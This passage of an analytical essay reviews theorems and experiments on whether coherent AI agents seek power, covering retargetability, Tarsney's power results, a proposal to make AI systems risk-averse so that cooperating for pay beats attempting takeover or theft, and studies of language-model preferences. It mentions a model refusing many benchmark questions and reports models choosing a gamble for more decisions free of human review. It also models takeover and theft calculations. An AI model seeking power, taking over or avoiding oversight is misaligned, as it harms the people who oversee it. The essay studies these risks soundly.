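The maximiser is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense. Whenever it chooses death, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes it choose life. The two swaps never produce the same arrangement of utilities, so it lives in at least twice as many arrangements as it dies in. In general, suppose that n rearrangements each turn every choice of the smaller set of outcomes into a choice of the larger one, and that no two of them ever produce the same arrangement. Then at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

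The theorem's claim about "most" goals compares the rearrangements of a single utility function and ignores ties. For the satisficer, two arrangements favour life, none favours death and four are ties. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour life under every rule it illustrates, but the paper's figures for the satisficer show one third. The theorem still holds, because the number of arrangements favouring life (two) is at least twice the number favouring death (zero).

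If the satisficer's threshold is 7, only the best outcome is acceptable, so it chooses like the maximiser. If the threshold is 0, every outcome is acceptable, and it stays alive two times out of three under all six arrangements because there are two ways to live and only one way to die. This agent tends to survive without caring whether it does, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

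The result also depends on the satisficer picking at random. An agent that takes the first acceptable outcome, and always considers death first, dies in four of the six arrangements when the threshold is 3.

The theorem's "most" counts every rearrangement of a utility function equally, regardless of how likely developers are to give a machine that goal. For example, rearranging the step utility over 0 to 20 clips can turn "at least nine" into a goal met by any of twelve scattered numbers of clips, and both goals count the same. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build a dangerous power-seeker, and that the results may not be a concern if the system shares human interests or isn't retargetable.

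They do speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where one early learning algorithm explored too poorly to leave the first room, whatever its reward. A better explorer can leave, and because far more outcomes are possible outside the room, most ways of reassigning its rewards among outcomes favour leaving. A limited goal that developers can easily swap for another may therefore be less reassuring than it seems, because the same training process could produce a power-seeker from a slightly different specification.

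### Power without knowing the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility over finitely many outcomes. He doubts coherence arguments and doesn't rest this assumption on them. With finitely many outcomes, utility is always bounded, so having bounded utility doesn't by itself exempt an agent from his results.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike and give every region of possible utility functions some chance, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over outcomes that it can bring about.

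In the simplest case, the more powerful position offers every gamble that the weaker one does and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position, though it may be indifferent. In the stronger case, the more powerful position extends the range of gambles in every direction. Whatever gamble the agent would have chosen in the weaker position, it can now move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so a random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

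The stronger case never applies to an agent that can already guarantee nine clips. A guarantee can't be made more certain, so no position extends the agent's range in every direction. The stronger case can apply to an agent that has only a 99% chance of getting nine clips.

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If an agent has a chance at such power, one can often predict what it will do without knowing its goal, because no position has a higher expected utility for any maximiser. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He makes an exception for agents that already have very good prospects without seeking power, or that have a lot to lose by seeking it. The capped agent at 99% meets both conditions, since it would lose everything by failing.

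Below that level, the kind of power an agent wants depends on its goal. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
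| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The figures are expected utilities. The agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants to bring about the one good one. For example, an agent that needs nine clips in a world where clips are plentiful is easy to please and mostly wants protection. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position a random agent will probably choose.

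Tarsney reports arguments from two other philosophers who doubt that power-seeking is a default. Gallow accepts that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals but doesn't count power among them. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, so the claim that power is useful becomes uninteresting. Thorstad, who described the traveller looking for a hotel room, examines the theorems about reinforcement learning and argues that they don't strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe.

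Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, also imply that agents may accept costs or risks to gain power. He concedes that real options rarely offer strictly more of everything, because most actions close off some possibilities. He also gives no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. We can therefore infer little from the theorems about a system whose designers chose a modest goal for it, unless training produces a different goal.

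An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want incompatible things and won't defer to each other. An agent that needs nine paperclips is less likely to end up in such a conflict than one that wants to use all the metal on Earth.

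### Making AI systems cautious about resources

A recent proposal accepts that AI systems will want more resources and tries to limit the risks they take to get them. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Their preferred utility for wealth of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where a larger α means more caution. Utility rises with every dollar but never reaches 1.

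Suppose an AI system's utility from x dollars is 1 − e^(−αx), with α = 0.01. It thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and it gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. The expected utility of taking over is at most 0.5, and that of cooperating is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so cooperating is better once x is above about $393. A system whose utility was proportional to its resources would need a promise of about 98% of the universe.

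These preferences are coherent, however strange they look. The system maximises expected utility for any positive α, so the usual money pumps give it no reason to become bolder.

Thornley and MacAskill chose this function partly because wealth doesn't change the system's attitude to risk. Adding $1,000 to every outcome multiplies the gap between each outcome's utility and 1 by the same number, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. By contrast, an agent with utility x/(x + 9) becomes more willing to gamble as it gets richer. Repetition doesn't change the system's attitude either. It rejects a gamble with gain X when the average of e^(−αX) is above 1. For independent gambles these averages multiply, so if it rejects each gamble separately, it also rejects all of them together.

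Too much caution, measured here by α, can lead a system to steal. With α at 0.01, the system prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but with α at 0.1 it prefers to steal. Trainers still have a wide range to aim for, because a system with α as low as 0.000001 would cooperate for about $3.94 million.

Thornley and MacAskill concede that a system with no interest in acquiring resources might be safer, but they think it would be hard to train because AI systems need resources for many training tasks. A utility function that stopped rising at $500 would be coherent, but once the system had a secure $500, more pay would give it no reason to work.

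The proposal has the same weakness as the capped agent at 99%. No payment is enough if the system is more confident of taking over than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with earlier, less powerful systems, which could reveal any hidden goals and help make later systems safe.

Another difficulty is that their utility function has a ceiling but no floor if outcomes can be worse than having nothing. They imagine a system that prefers more blue paperclips and fewer red ones. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue clips minus the number of red ones. An outcome with 2,000 red clips and no blue ones has a utility of about −485 million. The system would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue clips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. Because utility has no floor, an infinite gamble with ever larger losses would also cause the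 kind of trouble Lin had with her ticket.

Such a system might seize power to prevent a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the system can use payment to soften the catastrophe, which is nearly as valuable to it as preventing the catastrophe. In their example, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full catastrophe and a 10.2% chance of one softened by 394 blue clips. The softened catastrophe is only about 2% as bad, so cooperating is very slightly better. This reply depends on the system being able to spend its payment in time to soften the catastrophe.

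Even if these preferences are coherent, training may not produce them. Trainers can offer only small gambles, so a model's caution has to carry over from those to a chance of taking over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests this by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to be cautious at low stakes. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) trained models on written descriptions of a cautious character and found that this also made them favour short-term reward. It advises against relying on this kind of training for safety until researchers understand these side effects.

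## Experiments on people and language models

Most of the money pumps so far have been thought experiments, but economists have run a few on real people. They used preference reversals, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. Suppose someone prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a 30% chance of $13, but prices the first bet at $3.50 and the second at $5. If she will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell her the second bet for $5, let her swap it for the first, and then buy the first back for $3.50. She ends up with no bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

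Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded in this way with people who showed preference reversals. The reversals disappeared after about three rounds. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985), Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien found that trading made the reversals smaller but no less frequent.

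People who violate the axioms can lose real money, but some learn quickly when the same loss recurs. They may take the first loss only because they didn't foresee the trades, which Gustafsson wouldn't count as irrational. The person in the example can also stop the pump just by lowering her price for the long shot to $3.50, without wanting any more money than before. The stakes were too small to show whether anyone's desire for money has an upper limit.

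### People who stop searching

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, gave people lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some work. People could change their selection at any time, and the researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave people a reason to select the best option they had found so far, so the researchers could follow the search as it happened.

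Most people worked through the options one at a time and stopped when they found one above a certain level, which changed with the task. This is much as Simon described. But everyone presumably preferred more money to less and stopped because the arithmetic was tiring, so the experiment is good evidence that people satisfice when they search, but not that they only want "enough". It also didn't test whether someone holding a good option would swap it for a worse one that was still acceptable.

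### Preference cycles in larger models

Language models are easier to question at length. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of events drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each pair to them in both orders. They then gave every event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the formula

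P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

fitted the answers as well as possible. Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability, which is 50% when the gap is zero.

The formula predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. The utility that larger models assigned to a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

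This is evidence that coherence rose with scale, but it doesn't show that the largest models can't be money-pumped. 500 events form about 20.7 million triples. If only one in a thousand were cyclic, about 20,000 cycles would remain, and one is enough for a money pump. Mazeika and colleagues also didn't offer the models any trades.

They also didn't test for a ceiling. They treated a model's decisiveness as a sign of Completeness, which could mislead anyone looking for a ceiling. The capped paperclip agent satisfies Completeness, but because it is indifferent between nine clips and twenty, it would look less complete on this measure than an agent that always prefers more clips.

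To compare quantities of different goods, the researchers fitted curves of the form a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. When a is positive, the curve flattens as N grows but never stops rising, since going from 100 units to 1,000 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. They dropped goods that the curve fitted badly, which could have included goods whose utility to a model stopped rising past some quantity.

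Their results on power bear more directly on whether coherent models prefer to have more. The researchers scored events by how much power each would give an AI system, then compared the scores with the models' utilities. The scores for non-coercive power matched the utilities moderately well, and the match didn't grow with scale. With some exceptions, larger models had a stronger preference against coercive power. So the preference for power didn't generally rise over the range of models in which preference cycles became rarer.

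Nearly all of this evidence concerns stated preferences. In one check, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This tested whether two kinds of answer agree, and no model had to act on its choice.

Even the larger models might be exploitable because of how they value delayed payments. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of up to 60 months. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better, under which a payment in n months is worth its face value divided by (1 + kn), for some constant k. If k is 0.1, an agent that always discounts from the present prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982. A year in advance, its preference is reversed, because it values the two payments at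 $455 and $470. If it holds a claim to the later payment, it will foresee swapping it for the earlier one and losing the extra $80, so it may pay a trader not to offer the swap. The study measured delays from a single starting point, so it didn't establish whether any model's preference would reverse as the date approached.

### Making one option better by degrees

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that a good fit to a fixed list of choices shows coherent values. They took events from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, changing one property at a time. After checking these "ladders" with people and another language model, they kept 100. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated events, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, moving up the ladder should never make it less likely to choose the ladder's event.

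On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for a base model not trained as an assistant to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. Yet when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

A drop can reveal the kind of cycle that the dean exploited, in which a model prefers rung five to rung four, rung four to an unrelated event, and that event to rung five. But the test also counts a fall from 95% to 90% as a failure, even though the model usually prefers the ladder's event at both rungs. And each curve has six steps, so a drop at any of them fails the whole curve. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a failure at about 8% of them. The pass rate is therefore more consistent with a low rate of cycles than it first appears.

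Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Among the GPT-5.4 models with reasoning off, the smallest scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

The test allows a curve to go flat, so an agent with a ceiling could in principle pass, depending on how it broke ties. If the agent valued two rungs the same as the unrelated event and tossed a fair coin each time, the higher rung would score below the lower one about 44% of the time. Random tie-breaking probably explains few of the actual failures, because the models mostly gave the same answer on every trial.

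The choice of ladders also kept the study from showing satiation. Ajayi and colleagues excluded books, films and games because their value tapers off with time. They also excluded events that could vary only in quantity, which would have ruled out "nine clips" and "twenty clips". All the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers didn't compare them with anything the models did.

### Portfolios and the order of the options

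In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return (2% to 18%) and its standard deviation (10% to 55%), which measures how widely returns vary. Each model had to reply at once with a single letter.

All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk when one was available, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. Scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1 for four of the models, where 1 means no cycles in the triples that could reveal one.

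The models were much more sensitive to presentation. When offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o and several others nearly always picked the same label. This does no harm in an exact tie, but the bias can also decide a close choice. Adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than the other two, changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two to the other. For Gemma 4, the most affected model, the average score corresponded to a change in the odds between the original pair by a factor of about 15. This violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is separate from the Independence axiom.

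Before looking for cycles, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. This is sensible for measuring a preference, but a trader could exploit the order instead. Most of the models whose internal scores they could read favoured the first option. If a model held A, a trader could offer to swap it for B, listing B first, and then offer to swap B for a slightly worse version of A, listing that first. If the bias outweighed the difference between the options, the model would accept both swaps and end up with the worse version of A. Buchanan and Foster mention the danger of money pumps, but they didn't run one.

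They did find that every model was averse to risk. They assumed that the utility of a return of x% is x − βx², where a larger β means more aversion, and estimated β at about 0.003 to 0.011 across the models.

This function reaches its maximum at x = 1/(2β) and then falls. The maximum is at a return of about 44% for the most cautious model and about 161% for the least cautious. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that every model stops preferring higher returns at some point. But the maximum comes from the formula the researchers chose, and they never asked a model to choose between a guaranteed return of 44% and a guaranteed return of 60%.

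Their last experiment bears on whether coherence pushes preferences towards a straight line. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion and tested it on new portfolios:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Transitivity score | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly risk-neutral | 0.00009 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Moderately risk-averse | 0.00456 | 0.958 | 0.800 |
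| Original | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.920 |

The nearly risk-neutral version was the most coherent by these two measures, but the original was more coherent than the moderate version despite being more risk-averse. The results show no sign of a steady trade-off between risk aversion and coherence, though they cover only three versions of one small model. The experiment shows that trainers can choose how quickly a model's utility flattens, at least for hypothetical portfolios.

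### Newer models and the average payoff

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, found the clearest sign that more consistent models have less limited preferences. In their basic test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which were points in an imaginary game, and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that compares only averages switches to the guaranteed amount at about 9.5 tokens, since the offers were in whole numbers.

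GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Over the same generations, the full-size models also became less sensitive to details such as the order of the options and the format of the answer when the wording of the question stayed the same.

The researchers didn't try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values extra tokens, so this wasn't designed as a test of satiation. But if an agent's utility rises by one per token up to a ceiling of K, where K is between 10 and 20, the gamble is worth K/2 to it, and it takes any larger certain amount. A ceiling of 15 would put the switch at 7.5, very close to GPT-4.1's. GPT-5.6's switch would require a ceiling of about 19, near the top of the test's range. Ordinary risk aversion could explain GPT-4.1's choices just as well. One could distinguish the two explanations by asking the model to choose between a certain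 15 tokens and a certain 20.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it. The older models could usually calculate it too, but they more often decided against it because of the details of the situation. In the GPT family, the share of sampled answers that followed the average without engaging with the situation rose from 35% to 93%.

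No axiom requires an agent to maximize the average number of tokens, since utility need not equal that number. In one scenario, an AI system could choose between making 34 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the gamble because its average was 45. Claude Opus 5 turned the gamble down even when the certain option was 14 instead of 34, and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. A coherent agent could have either attitude.

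Three other results count against the idea that models become more coherent only as their goals become unbounded. The first comes from scenarios where a bad result would cross a stated threshold, such as a bridge closing or a regulator seizing a bank. Some models avoided crossing the threshold even when that meant a lower average outcome. Across three matched cases, changes in wording moved their switching point by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in three cases without a stated threshold. A model can therefore be stable because it consistently follows a bounded goal. The sample is small, however, and stability under rewording is a weaker property than satisfying the axioms.

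Second, leading models became more cautious as the sums of money grew. They chose between a certain amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times some average. When the average was $10, Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 10% of it for certainty, and at $10 million it would give up 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure rose from zero to about 8%. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its payoff gives up 13.4% at any scale. In the standard family of utility functions where this percentage stays constant, anything above 13.4% implies a ceiling on utility. Sonnet 5's answers at the top of the range are therefore what one might expect from an agent with bounded utility, though they could also reflect caution learned from human writing. Nobody knows what it would do with larger sums.

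The third exception is Opus 5 itself, which was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In a question about a teachers' pension fund, its explanation was that a surplus would have "real but bounded value", while a shortfall would hurt people who couldn't recover from it. That is an argument for a utility function that flattens near a target, although a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its choice. Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models in the basic test, although the paper's text calls it the most stable. Its answers varied about ten times as much between repetitions as those of the next most variable model. The researchers left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the analysis because it refused so many of the questions.

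None of the models received anything for their choices. Some prompts attached a hypothetical consequence to the tokens, such as extra processors for the model or money for a person. When this reliably changed a model's choices, it nearly always made the model more cautious, but models that reacted to one consequence often ignored another. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict how a model behaves as an agent, and cite other work that found only a weak connection between the two.

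### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have tested whether a trader can exploit a satisficing language model. None of these four studies gave a model an item and then offered it a series of swaps, and none used a model built to satisfice. The small tests of aspiration-based planners didn't include a trader either.

Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train one model to maximise the expected value of min(x, 9) minus a small cost for spending, and another to apply the threshold rule to averages and break ties by spending less. Both would then face the earlier draw between eight clips and twenty, where a trader offers nine clips for $1 after a draw of eight. If each model had learned its rule and could look ahead, only the threshold model should pay 10 cents to keep the trader away. The models would have to make the trades and bear the costs themselves, because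 a model that describes the right choice in a questionnaire may not make it when it has clips to lose.
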